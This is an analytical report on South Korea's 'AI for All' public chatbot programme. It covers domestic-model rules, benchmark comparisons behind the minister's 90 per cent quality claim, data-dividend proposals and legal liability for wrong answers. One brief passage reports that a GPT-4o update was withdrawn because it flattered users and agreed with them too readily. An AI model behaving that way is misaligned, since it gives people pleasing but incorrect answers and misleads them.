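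The AI for All services may use different model versions from those in the competition. KT, for example, has chosen Upstage's Solar Pro 4 and Solar Mini 4, so the ministry's assessment of Solar Open 2 is only indirect evidence about KT's service.

### What makes a model domestic?

The ministry's definition clearly excludes a foreign model that a Korean company has trained a little further on Korean text. After Naver's disqualification, it also appears to exclude a model with a ready-made foreign encoder. Other kinds of reuse have caused less trouble.

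The Korea Times' *LG unveils 750 bil.-parameter frontier AI model K-EXAONE 2.0* (2026) describes the competition as one for models "developed from scratch using domestic technology". Taken literally, that would rule out K-EXAONE 2.0, which builds on an earlier LG model, but the ministry let it through in August. That decision seems right, because LG had developed the earlier model itself, and starting again would have used computing time without making the new one any more Korean. Woohyung Lim, LG AI Research's co-president, also maintains that his researchers completed every stage of development independently.

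The training data are harder to classify as domestic. About 70 per cent of the data for Motif 3 came from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, and SK Telecom relied on the same collection for much of its English text. SK Telecom also generated training data with other developers' open models and its own. A model trained on such data can pick up some of the other models' tendencies and mistakes without containing any of their parameters. If "domestic" referred to the origin of the data, Motif 3 might not qualify, even though Motif trained every parameter itself.

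Naver's plans since its disqualification show how unclear the boundary can be. In July, Naver announced that it was developing its HyperCLOVA X models "to be based on" Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra models. A month earlier, NAVER Cloud (2026) had argued that its work with Nvidia was still sovereign AI because it trained the model from scratch on its own data and helped Nvidia improve the design. These descriptions can both be true if Naver is borrowing the design and training methods, which should be acceptable under the ministry's definition, since SK Telecom borrowed a method from DeepSeek. If Naver is starting from Nvidia's finished parameters, it is not training the model from scratch.

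The best definition depends on what the state wants to guard against. If it fears that foreign companies will cut off online access, a foreign open model on Korean servers gives good protection, because the copy would keep working. For an everyday assistant, it might be almost as useful as a Korean model. But the copy would gradually become outdated if the foreign developer stopped publishing new versions, and South Korea could replace it only if Korean companies knew how to train their own. Companies learn this by training a model from start to finish, so a strict definition makes sense for a competition meant to build expertise, though less so as a measure of how good a public service is.

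Naver is hard to judge by this test. It had trained a language model that scored well enough to continue in the competition, and an encoder is usually a much smaller job, so there was little doubt about its general ability. But the competition would have given it a reason to learn to train an encoder as well.

AI for All is less strict than the competition. Its 80 and 50 per cent rules allow up to 30 per cent of a service's models to count as Korean without meeting the competition's standard. It is unclear whether this includes foreign open models that Korean companies have adapted, because the standard may concern quality as well as origin. Companies that lost the competition can evidently still take part in AI for All. KT won its place with a team that included Motif and NC AI, which both lost because of their scores, not the origin of their models.

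### A second project for a stronger model

The government now doubts that the competition can produce a model close enough to the best in the world. On the day of the August cut, Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reported that the ministry was sceptical about splitting GPUs among several developers and might concentrate on a single large model. In September the ministry asked for 4.7 trillion won, half of its proposed AI budget for 2027, for a new frontier AI project. Bae argued that South Korea needed a frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other countries, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

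The plan for the frontier AI project allots about 3.9 trillion won to 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won to training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The project is due to start in March 2027. The final budget left the ministry's total AI spending unchanged, so the project has probably kept most of its money.

This would be a very large increase in computing power. The training run for A.X K2 took about 36,000 GPU-days, which 10,000 chips could provide in less than four days even if a Vera Rubin were no faster than a B200, although a single run loses some efficiency when it is spread over so many chips. The money for data addresses another weakness. Nvidia's free collections are available to all the developers and to their foreign competitors, so the Korean models need other material to gain an advantage.

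The state would buy a stake in the project instead of only supporting companies, so the public could share in any returns. Companies taking part would have to match the state's investment with private money. Ryu said the government might set up a special company where leading developers would work together on the project. The immediate aim is to compete with the best Chinese open models, a more modest goal than the word "frontier" suggests.

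Critics asked what this left for the older project. By late September, Nam was describing it as adrift, because the ministry was reportedly reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. Han Dong-hoon, an independent legislator, rejected the explanation that American and Chinese progress had changed the situation. He wrote that both countries were already making progress when the government designed the competition, and that a strategy had been missing.

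Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, made a more practical objection. He told The Korea Times in October that if the new project succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use its model and ignore the ones from the competition. He wondered whether the state was continuing the competition merely to stick to its policy. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the ministry to define its goal first, since next year's frontier will differ from today's. He also suggested that it consider upgrading existing models, and warned against paying twice for the same data.

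The ministry replied that the frontier project would run alongside the competition. It is meant for national security and other major problems, while the competition's models are for industry and the public sector. Bae argued that not every use needs an enormous model, and that cost, speed, security and specialist knowledge matter too. AI for All is a good example, because a service that answers millions of questions about the weather and housing benefits needs an inexpensive model more than it needs the country's most capable one. Lee Seong-yeob's prediction seems too simple for such a service.

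However, the ministry has changed the purpose of the older project. It originally aimed to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models, but Ryu now says it will focus on models for particular industries and practical uses. Each finalist was promised 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. Ryu says they will still get them, but they may now choose between joining the frontier project and developing their existing models for industry. If both choose the frontier project, the ministry will have to find someone else to develop the industry models.

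## The claim of 90 per cent of foreign paid quality

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon described the quality of AI for All in three different ways within eight days.

On 25 November Bae told reporters that he had tried the service and that it was better than he had expected. He thought it could compete with American services to some degree, according to 안 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' 써본 배경훈 "美 AI 서비스와 경쟁할 수 있겠다"*. On 1 December he told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90 per cent as good as the paid services of some foreign AI companies, according to AsiaOne, while 송 reported him as saying that it had already reached 90 per cent of their performance. The next day he said the quality would be on a par with that of global companies' services, The Korea Herald reported.

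None of these three reports names a test, a comparison product or any data behind the number. They also don't say which of the three services Bae meant. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT use different models, so one percentage for all of them can only be an average, a minimum or a general impression. The word "paid" is also vague, since a foreign subscription may buy a stronger model, longer reasoning, extra tools or more questions a day.

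The two December statements could both be true if on 2 December Bae was comparing AI for All with free foreign services, and those services were also about 90 per cent as good as the paid ones. But AI for All would then offer roughly what people can already get for free, and Bae had told the cabinet that such a service would have no merit.

### What 90 per cent could mean

Suppose a paid foreign model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a Korean model answers 81. The Korean model has 90 per cent of the foreign model's score, but it makes 19 errors where the foreign model makes 10. The proportional difference in errors is larger when the foreign model is better. If the foreign model gets 99 right, 90 per cent of that is about 89, so the Korean model makes about 11 errors where the foreign model makes 1.

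Multiple-choice tests make the gap look smaller than it is. With four options, random guessing would get about 25 of 100 questions right. Subtracting 25 from both scores in the first example leaves 65 and 56, a ratio of 86 per cent.

The gap widens when an agent has to get several steps right in a row. Over five steps, 99 per cent accuracy at each gives a success rate of about 95 per cent, while 89 per cent accuracy gives only 56 per cent.

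Bae may have meant a measure other than correct answers. For example, an average user rating of 4.05 out of 5 is 90 per cent of a rating of 4.5. Or the ministry could have asked people to compare pairs of answers without knowing which service wrote them, and found the Korean answer at least as good in 90 of 100 cases. That would be a much better result than 81 correct answers to the foreign service's 90.

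### How Korean models compare in Korean

The most useful independent comparison comes from Seoul National University, where researchers tested Korean and foreign models on 9,396 questions in Korean, covering science, mathematics, emotions, common sense, literature and following instructions. 서 (2026) reported the results on 20 October in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*. The table shows the best Korean and best foreign scores in each area, and the last two columns are calculated from those scores.

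| Area | Best Korean model | Best foreign model | Korean score as share of foreign | Errors per 100, Korean and foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Kakao's Kanana 2, 95.41 | Claude Opus 4.7, 99.12 | 96% | 4.6 and 0.9 |
| Difficult science | Kakao's Kanana 2, 88.52 | GPT-5.5, 97.77 | 91% | 11.5 and 2.2 |
| Mathematics | SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 Light, 82.18 | GPT-5.5, 96.29 | 85% | 17.8 and 3.7 |
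| Common sense and context | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, 69.77 | Claude Opus 4.7, 93.37 | 75% | 30.2 and 6.6 |
| Understanding literature | KT's Mi:dm 2.0 Base, 86.65 | Claude Opus 4.7, 98.76 | 88% | 13.4 and 1.2 |
| Understanding emotions | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, 61.06 | Claude Opus 4.7, 79.23 | 77% | Scored in points |
| Following instructions | Kakao's Kanana 2, 76.58 | Gemma 4 31B, 85.02 | 90% | 23.4 and 15.0 |

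The seven ratios average 86 per cent, so Bae's number is not absurd. But a user can learn little from such a ratio. The literature ratio is 88 per cent, close to his figure, yet the best Korean model made almost eleven times as many mistakes as the best foreign one.

The average also overstates the performance of Korean models, because it takes the best of five model families in each area and no single model did that well. A service with a good router could come closer to that average by sending each question to the right model. On these results, Kakao's team has the best selection, since it plans to use Kanana and EXAONE models, which between them led the Korean families in five of the seven areas.

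Common sense was the weakest area, which matters because the services are meant to understand people who do not phrase their questions well. A tenant who says that her landlord wants her out by spring may be asking about housing support, and the model has to infer that.

Price was a poor guide to how well the models followed instructions. Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run, did better than both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Kanana 2 came within three points of Opus.

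The test is already somewhat out of date for both the Korean and the foreign models. SK Telecom plans to use A.X K2 in its service, not A.X 4.0, and LG has since developed the much larger K-EXAONE 2.0. Upstage's Solar, which will answer most questions in KT's service, was not among the five Korean families tested. The Korean services may therefore do better than the table suggests. But the foreign companies have released newer models too. In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...").

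### The international index

The science ministry itself cited the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it announced the results of its model competition in August. Lee reported that all four Korean models scored above 31 and that the best, Motif 3, scored 47. Since 47 is 90 per cent of about 52, Motif 3 would meet Bae's standard only against a foreign model that scored 52 or less. A Korean model that scored 31 would meet it only against one that scored about 34 or less.

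The spread among the Korean models is a bigger problem for Bae's claim. A model that scores 31 has only two-thirds of Motif 3's score, a wider gap than the one he described between Korean and foreign services. The quality of an answer therefore depends heavily on which model gives it. KT has Motif's model but wants to use it for very long texts, so most KT users will seldom benefit from it.

The ministry also pointed out that the research organisation Epoch AI had listed all four as notable models. This is a mark of recognition, but the list does not measure how far one model is behind another.

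### Tests by the developers

Public benchmarks mostly use tasks designed around English, as SK Telecom notes in its *A.X K2 Technical Report*. A good international score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model understands Korean law or manners. Researchers have developed several Korean tests to fill this gap, and *KLEAR* (2026), a paper on evaluating models in Korean, describes three of them.

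CLIcK, from 2024, has 1,995 multiple-choice questions on Korean language and culture, including history, society and law. KMMLU-Pro, from 2025, has 2,822 questions from the licensing exams for 14 professions, in fields such as law, tax, accounting and medicine. KMMLU-Redux, also from 2025, has 2,587 questions from technical qualification exams. It revises an older test to remove flaws such as wrong answers and questions that gave the answer away. A high score on KMMLU-Pro is a good sign that a service can explain taxes, but weaker evidence that it can work out a particular household's tax bill, because an exam question supplies all the facts and a real user often leaves some out.

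Upstage tested Solar Open 2 on CLIcK, KMMLU-Pro and other Korean tests, including one on law and one on medicine. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, it had the highest average score of the models compared. However, the only closed foreign models in the comparison were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which are fast, cheaper models rather than their makers' best. Upstage also ran the tests itself and wrote three of them. The results are decent evidence that a Korean model can match the smaller foreign ones in Korean, but they do not support a claim about the best paid services. The same model could reach over 100 per cent of one foreign product's score and well under 90 per cent of another's, so the percentage depends heavily on which product is chosen for comparison.

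SK Telecom has its own test, KS-Eval, with 1,800 questions on common sense, following instructions, long texts, and science and mathematics. The company chose these areas because its services often need them. This makes the test relevant, but outsiders cannot easily check a score when the same company trains the model and sets the questions.

One of SK Telecom's other tests contains 836 questions about manufacturing, of which 166 cannot be answered. Half of the overall score depends on whether the model recognises these, so a model that always gave an answer could score no more than 50 per cent. This scoring would suit AI for All, because someone asking about a benefit is much better off hearing "I don't know" than an invented deadline.

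Two tests from June 2026 come closer to what an agent does. *K-BrowseComp* tests web browsing in Korean contexts, and *Ko-WideSearch* tests whether an agent can find every member of a set. An agent needs the second skill to list all the clinics in a district that open on Sundays, because a user couldn't tell from the list alone that three were missing.

### Why a good model can make a poor service

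Model scores alone would not settle Bae's claim, because users will judge the whole service. Its search function may matter more than a few points on an exam. If a foreign model read official notices correctly 99 per cent of the time but its search found the right notice for 80 per cent of questions, it would answer correctly from the notice about 79 per cent of the time. A Korean service whose model was right 90 per cent of the time and whose search succeeded for 95 per cent of questions would reach about 86 per cent.

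These numbers are invented, but they show how local data could make up for weaker models, as the companies claim it will. Lee Hong-chul, who is in charge of KT's agent business, conceded in October that foreign services were of very high quality. He argued that they fell short when people wanted to get something done, according to 김. On that measure, AI for All could even beat the paid services, but only where its links to Korean shops and offices work.

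Long reasoning often improves answers to difficult questions, but it is slow and ties up chips. A company might publish a score from its long-reasoning mode and serve most people with a faster one. Heavy demand could also force the companies to slow the service, shorten answers or switch to smaller models, so the service could be worse in its first week than when Bae tried it.

A test of the whole service could also credit Korean models with answers that came from foreign ones. If a team uses its small allowance of foreign models for the hardest questions, the service will score better, but the score will be a less accurate measure of Korean AI.

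### The closed trial

The July plan allowed the companies to open their trial to the whole population in September if they were ready. Lee Jong-geun, an official in the ministry's AI policy planning division, admitted then that the schedule was tight, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. The trial instead began on 16 October and was closed to the public. It was meant to check how finished the services were and whether they could carry out tasks in real conditions, 유 reported that day. The government had also scheduled its first inspection for 16 October, to look at the trial services and how the companies would run them.

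More than six weeks later, the testers were still people connected with the services. Neither the ministry nor the companies appear to have published any findings, so it is unclear how many people took part, what they asked or how often the answers were wrong. Bae may have based his 90 per cent figure on the trial's results, but he has not said so.

A trial like this is useful for finding broken buttons, failed logins and obviously wrong answers, but much less useful for measuring quality. People who work on a service know what it can do and tend to phrase their questions accordingly. They are also unlikely to include many 75-year-olds who have never used a chatbot, and they are too few to show what happens when a million people log in on the same evening.

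Rare errors are even harder to find. If the testers asked 10,000 questions and saw no dangerous answers, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At 25.6 million questions a day, roughly what the state's chips could handle on the ministry's planning ratio, that rate would mean almost 7,700 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the testers' questions resemble the public's, which is doubtful.

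For the model competition in August, the ministry recruited 200 members of the public to try four Korean models over four days. The panel matched the population by age and sex, from teenagers to people in their sixties, according to 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*. A similar panel could provide a better test by comparing the three services with named foreign subscriptions without knowing which was which. It would need some people over 70, since the telephone service is partly for them. With 200 people, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the ministry would also need a larger panel to detect small differences.

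Lee Jong-geun said in July that the performance users feel mattered more than benchmark figures, and that the number of users would probably decide which services were good. He also suggested that the ministry consider replacing a company whose service attracted very few. User numbers are easy to count and hard to dispute, but a service can gain users through a prominent place in KakaoTalk as well as through good answers, and people won't leave over mistakes they don't notice. Lee's view makes Bae's percentage harder to interpret, because almost nobody outside the project had used the services when Bae announced it.

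### What the services have to displace

In July, Kim and Han reported 23 million generative AI users. That figure is an upper limit on the number of people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Some of the 23 million use Korean assistants such as SK Telecom's A., and many probably use several services.

If the public services reach Bae's 90 per cent, the 2 million or so people who subscribe could save their fees, but many of them presumably pay because they want the last 10 per cent. Non-subscribers would gain only if the existing free versions are less than 90 per cent as good as the paid ones.

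Bae was less confident in September. He said that people already used foreign AI a great deal, and that he had high hopes for the three teams but also many worries. If the new services differed little from what Korean telecoms and internet companies already offered, people might be badly disappointed the first time they tried them, according to 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패" [현장]*. His promise of nearly the quality of a paid service makes that disappointment more likely if the services fall short.

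Han and Shin (2026), in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*, reported a target of 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026, the same number Kakao has set for itself. That would equal 22 per cent of the country's generative AI users, though they might still use ChatGPT.

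## Free service, paid subscription or "data dividend"

At the cabinet meeting of 1 December, Bae Kyung-hoon presented free use as the main advantage of AI for All. President Lee Jae-myung replied that free use was "not very desirable" and asked for a method that would not be free but would put no burden on people. The government has not yet said what that method might be.

### The exchange in cabinet

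Lee objected partly because he thought people would undervalue a free service. He said they should pay for it even if they got the money back, as 최 reported. He also worried that the companies would have no reason to work hard if the state kept paying them a fixed amount. He suggested giving people coupons to spend on the service they preferred, so that a company would earn more if more people chose it, according to 김 (2026), in *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*.

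Lee thought that people accustomed to foreign AI would need an extra reason to switch. He proposed a "data dividend", a reward that would grow with use, because heavy use would improve the service. 송 reported that Lee wanted citizens to test AI for All and support it as fans had supported the band BTS. Lee also suggested points that people could earn by studying with the service and convert into local currency (vouchers valid only in one area).

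Bae did not oppose rewards, and said that users who shared records of their activity might receive mileage points. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether users should pay for the service.

Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, described an earlier cabinet meeting, apparently in May, at which Bae said the service would be free through 2028 and private companies would then take the lead. Lee answered that many people might leave if they had to pay after getting used to a free service. He preferred to guarantee everyone a minimum level of AI and charge for better features.

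The ministry's July rules let companies add advertising or charge for specialised and advanced functions, 안 reported. But companies had to keep the essential functions free even after the state's computing resources ran out, according to Bahk (2026) in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*. A compulsory fee for basic use would therefore change the terms on which the three teams applied.

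On 1 December, 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reported that the government would offer the services free while it considered vouchers and a data dividend. The ministry still described them as free the next day. No fee, refund or dividend appears to have followed by 5 December, so the services will almost certainly be free at launch. Lee's argument in May implies that launching them free will make it harder to charge for them later.

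### Who would pay under each option

| Option | Who pays | Who gains | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | The state, and the companies for anything it does not cover | All users, especially heavy ones | Any use |
| Fee refunded in local currency | Users at first, then whoever funds the refund | Local shops, and the companies if they keep the fee | Subscribing and claiming the refund |
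| Coupon for a service of the user's choice | The state | The companies that attract most users | Winning customers |
| Payment for usage records | The state or the companies | Users who share their records | Producing records |

Free use is the simplest option and the most likely to reach people who have never tried AI. Lee's claim that people would value a free service less is doubtful. KakaoTalk is free, and most Korean users of generative AI rely on free versions of foreign chatbots. In a Kenyan experiment, published in 2010 as *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas offered pregnant women mosquito nets at different prices. Demand fell by 60 percentage points when the price rose from zero to 60 US cents, and the women who paid were no more likely to use their nets than those who got them free. A chatbot is a very different product, and Lee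 would give the money back, but the experiment suggests that a small fee doesn't necessarily make people value something more.

Lee's point about the companies is stronger, but the ministry can reward popular services without charging anyone, and it already plans to. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's AI policy chief, told Han and Shin that the ministry would probably give more chips to the services people used most, once it could compare them around March. Of the 250 billion won proposed for 2027, about 170 billion is for renting chips, 50 billion is for agents from outside developers, and 30 billion is to be split equally among the three teams. Only the 30 billion won is the sort of fixed payment Lee criticised.

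### What a refunded fee would cost

Suppose each service charged 10,000 won a month and 10 million people subscribed. Both numbers are illustrative, since the government has proposed no fee, and 10 million is the number of daily users that the ministry expects its 2027 chips to handle. Each subscriber would pay 120,000 won a year, and a full refund would cost:

10,000 won × 12 months × 10 million users = 1.2 trillion won a year

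That is almost five times the 2027 budget for the whole programme. If the companies kept the fees and the state paid the refunds, 1.2 trillion won of public money would in effect go to the three companies through users' bank accounts. Users would exchange cash for vouchers of the same face value, and local shops would gain some business. The ministry's budget is meant to serve the same number of people, so the companies could make a very large profit.

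The state would pay almost nothing if the companies had to fund the refunds from the fees. But then they would earn nothing from an extra subscriber, so the fee would no longer give them the motive Lee wants. A fee of about 2,100 won a month would cut the annual refunds to roughly 250 billion won, which the state could afford more easily, especially if the companies used the income to rent their own chips.

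최 expected the government to discuss refunds equal to the fee or larger. If it refunded 11,000 won for every 10,000 paid, the bill would rise to 1.32 trillion won, and people would have a reason to subscribe even if they never used the service. If one subscriber in ten failed to claim the refund, those subscribers would together lose 120 billion won a year. Older people who find apps difficult might be among the most likely to miss out.

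A coupon avoids this problem because nobody has to pay first. Coupons worth 2,000 won a month for 10 million people would cost 240 billion won a year, nearly the whole programme budget. If the state also kept renting the chips, the 80 billion won left after the rental would cover coupons of only about 670 won a month per person.

Coupons would also favour Kakao if people chose the service that was easiest to find. The state could reduce this advantage by letting people use the coupons for other Korean assistants too. Kim Won-bae similarly proposed that the government help people use AI tools already on the market and reserve special support for vulnerable groups and public services. This would give start-ups outside the three teams a fairer chance, but the state would have to decide which products qualified.

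### Earlier versions of the dividend

Bae had already suggested a reward scheme in a social media post on 2 July, in which people would receive tokens for using AI and contributing to it. *배경훈 부총리 “모두의 AI로 'AI 강국' 실현”…토큰·수익 환원 제안* (박, 2026) reports that they could exchange these for points or credits to use more AI, and also describes the plan as one for returning revenue. Credits cost little for a company with spare chips to provide, but they are useless to someone who already has unlimited free access. They would make more sense for the paid extras.

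In an interview with The Economist published on 10 June, Lee said South Korea needed a new mechanism, similar to a basic income, to return part of the excess profits from the AI boom to the people. He regarded this as a long-term question, and two days earlier he had urged great caution even in debating it (한, 2026, *李대통령 "AI발 초과이익 국민에 돌려주기 위해 기본소득 같은 새 메커니즘 필요"*). Before he became president, Lee had also imagined the public owning 30 per cent of a future Korean company like Nvidia (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*).

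Those proposals would share profits among everyone, whether or not they used a chatbot. The December proposal would pay people according to how much they used one, so it is closer to a wage or a loyalty scheme than to a dividend. It would also need a different source of money, because the excess profits that Lee discussed in June were mainly those of chip makers, and AI for All has no profits to share.

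The idea of paying people for data is older than AI for All. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that people should receive small payments whenever a system earned money using information they had supplied. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl built on this argument in *Radical Markets* (2018), proposing that data be treated as labour. They argued that technology companies get data for almost nothing because people produce it as a by-product of using free services and have no bargaining power on their own. They wanted users to form something like trade unions, which could negotiate prices and help ensure the quality of the data.

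California's governor, Gavin Newsom, brought the term "data dividend" into mainstream politics in February 2019. He said Californians should share in the wealth created from their data and asked his staff to prepare a proposal, but no such payment became law. Lee tried a small version as governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. In 2020 the province paid users of its local-currency card about 120 won each from the proceeds of their spending data. That was too small to change behaviour, and it suggests that one person's records may be worth very little.

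Even a larger fund would pay each user little. If the government set aside 100 billion won a year, another illustrative figure, 10 million users would receive 10,000 won each, or about 830 won a month. Someone who asked ten questions a day would receive 2.7 won per question. Kim Won-bae noted that users' interactions may help improve an AI service but do not automatically bring in enough money to cover its computing costs. If they don't cover those costs, they cannot fund a dividend either, and taxpayers would have to pay for it.

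### Does more use make the service cleverer?

Lee's case for the dividend rests on the claim that users' conversations are useful, which is true only under certain conditions. A language model's parameters do not change while it answers questions, so it does not learn from conversations as they happen. To improve the model with them, the company must keep the records and have a right to use them. It must then remove private details, spam and repetition before its developers train a new version on what remains.

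The ministry's Lee Jong-geun said in July that the companies would use people's data either with their consent or after removing identifying information, and that the company running each service would store the data and be responsible for it. That company does not always develop the model. KT, for example, would have to share Ieum Cube's records with Upstage before Upstage could learn from them. Three competing companies will also collect their records separately, and none has an obvious reason to help the others.

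*WildChat* (2024) provides evidence that real conversations can be good training material. Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations. They gathered a million and showed that the collection could help train other models to follow instructions. The arrangement resembled a data dividend, with free AI use in place of money, and AI for All could collect more conversations than that on its first day. However, a model trained on WildChat learns partly from ChatGPT's answers, whereas a Korean service's records contain answers written by its own models, which teach those models much less. The useful new information is in what people ask, which answers they correct and whether they finish what they came to do.

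More feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said the update had included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably contributed to the problem. People sometimes prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. For example, a woman wrongly told that she qualifies for rent support will probably rate the answer highly before she discovers the mistake.

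Records can improve the service even if nobody trains a model on them. If 3,000 people ask about childbirth benefits and the search keeps finding last year's notice, an engineer can correct the search the same day. Such repairs may be the quickest way to benefit from usage. Lee is therefore partly right, although the benefit depends more on what the companies do with the records than on how many they have.

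It also shrinks as similar records accumulate. This year's state chips could handle 25.6 million questions a day. If only one in a thousand taught the developers something, they would still have 25,600 useful examples daily, more than people could carefully check. Another million questions about tomorrow's weather would add almost nothing. Posner and Weyl replied to this kind of objection that new and harder applications can make additional data valuable again. A Korean agent handling unusual benefit claims might be such an application, but then the companies should pay for the unusual cases rather than for all use.

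### Junk questions and private ones

A reward that grows with use gives people a reason to ask questions whose answers they don't want. At 2.7 won a question, a program that sent 10,000 questions a day would earn its owner about 27,000 won a day. On the ministry's planning figures, and assuming ten questions per user, renting the chips costs about 4.7 won per question, so the program would also waste about 47,000 won of scarce computing time each day. The owner's earnings would come out of honest users' rewards if the fund had a fixed size, or add to the state's bill if the rate per question were fixed.

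The companies could require a verified identity, cap daily rewards and exclude repetitive questions. These measures would stop the most obvious abuse, but people could still chat idly up to the daily limit. It would be better to pay for selected contributions, such as a correction that a reviewer confirms or a report that an agent failed to file a form. This follows the idea of data as labour more closely, since few employers pay people just for producing as much as possible. But it would cost more to run, and most users would receive nothing.

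Lee's proposal for study points has a similar weakness, because it is much easier for a service to record that someone opened a lesson than whether they learned anything. Points for passing a supervised test would be harder to abuse.

The privacy objection is more serious. People ask chatbots about illness, debt and family quarrels, and payment may encourage them to hand over records they would otherwise keep private. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in *Why Getting Paid for Your Data Is a Bad Deal* (2020) that such schemes treat privacy as a commodity and put the most pressure on people with little money. A conversation may also reveal information about someone who never agreed to share it. For example, a mother who asks about her son's depression could earn points for disclosing his medical history.

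Supporters can reply that people already give foreign companies their data and receive only the free service in return. A dividend would at least make the exchange visible and let Koreans refuse it. This argument is fair if people who refuse lose only the reward and keep the full basic service. It is weaker if the reward rises with every record, because people would then give up part of it each time they kept a conversation private.

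A flat payment for taking part would reduce that pressure, particularly if users could leave out any conversation and the companies excluded health and family matters by default. But Lee asked for a system that gives people more the more they use the service, and a flat payment would not do that. South Korea's privacy law determines whether users can give valid consent and what the companies may do with their records.

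## Who answers for errors, and how personal data are protected

At a parliamentary audit on 23 October, the opposition legislator Kim Jang-gyeom asked the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who would compensate people if AI for All made a mistake. His example was an older person who asks how to claim the basic pension, a monthly state payment to lower-income people aged 65 and over, and gets a wrong answer. Kim argued that the programme's name might lead the public to expect the state to compensate them, according to 서 and 안 (2026) in *모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나*.

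The state pays the basic pension only from the month in which someone applies, so late applicants cannot recover the payments they missed. If the AI's advice led a woman entitled to 300,000 won a month to apply a year late, she would lose 3.6 million won.

### Several companies behind one answer

The same wrong answer can have different causes. In KT's service, the search might return last year's notice, KT's software might drop an important condition when it shortens the text, or Upstage's model might misinterpret the text. On SK Telecom's telephone line, the software might transcribe the woman's date of birth incorrectly, or she might give the wrong date. Asking the question again may not reveal the cause, because a model can answer differently each time and the companies will keep updating their systems.

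Kim told Bae that the consortia and their mix of models made responsibility unclear. Bae replied that each service had an operator, however many models it used, and promised to clarify how the participating companies would share responsibility. That answer makes it clear where users should complain. A KT user should be able to complain to KT and leave it to recover any compensation from Upstage if Upstage was at fault. The answer works less well on a partner's page, since someone who presses the AI button on Zigbang may think they are dealing with Zigbang.

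Many organisations that work with agents are also unsure about this. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI. Eight said it was unclear how the law applied to each party's status and responsibility, the issue named most often, according to 최 (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대*. Kim wants guidelines that divide responsibility among model developers, service companies and suppliers of outside tools before an accident happens.

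### What an injured user would have to prove

The National Assembly Research Service, which advises legislators, concluded that users harmed by AI for All would struggle to get compensation because of how the programme is set up (summarised in 서, 2026, *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진*). At the audit, Kim also cited the Service's view that the state could hardly compensate users directly.

Much of the difficulty comes from ordinary Korean law. Under Article 750 of the Civil Act, the woman would have to show that the company caused her loss through an intentional or negligent wrongful act. One wrong answer does not prove negligence, because even a carefully built language model makes mistakes. She might do better under contract law, where a company that has failed to perform properly usually has to show that it was not at fault. But the company could reply that it never promised correct answers,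 and the terms of free chatbots often include a disclaimer to that effect. However, Korean law voids any clause that excuses a company's intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence, and a court can also reject one that shifts risk to customers without good reason.

A claim against the state looks weaker. The State Compensation Act covers unlawful acts that public officials, and private persons entrusted with public duties, commit in the course of those duties. KT answering a question on its own service does not fit that description well, even if the state supplied the chips. The woman would have a better case if a public office had given her the wrong information.

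On 6 November, 서 reported the science ministry's written reply to Kim's office. The ministry promised to make it easier for users to prove their case and get redress quickly. It planned to discuss terms of use under which the company would receive a user's report, investigate the harm and deal with compensation. It was also considering a procedure for users to view the usage records they need as evidence, or obtain them from the company. Less than six weeks before the launch, the ministry still had to agree the details with the companies.

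The terms would at least give the woman somewhere to complain. However, the company would have to deal with compensation but not necessarily pay it, and it would be investigating itself. The ministry could improve on this by setting a deadline for decisions and letting an outside body review them.

Kim wants each company's responsibility defined and access to records guaranteed by law, not just recommended, and said he would consider amending the law if necessary. He is right to emphasize access to records, because a company can change its terms and has the most reason to refuse the users who most need their records.

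The Personal Information Protection Act already lets people ask to see the personal data a company holds about them, which should cover most of a stored conversation. But the conversation would show the woman only that the answer was wrong. To find out why, she would need to know which model wrote it, which version of the pension notice the search found and how the system used that notice. A right of access that left out these internal records would help her much less.

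Kim Ha-na, a lawyer, has proposed going further by making companies prove they were not at fault. She was speaking about lawsuits by families of teenagers who died after conversations with a chatbot, but the argument also applies to the pension case, because the company has nearly all the evidence.

### When the AI can book and pay

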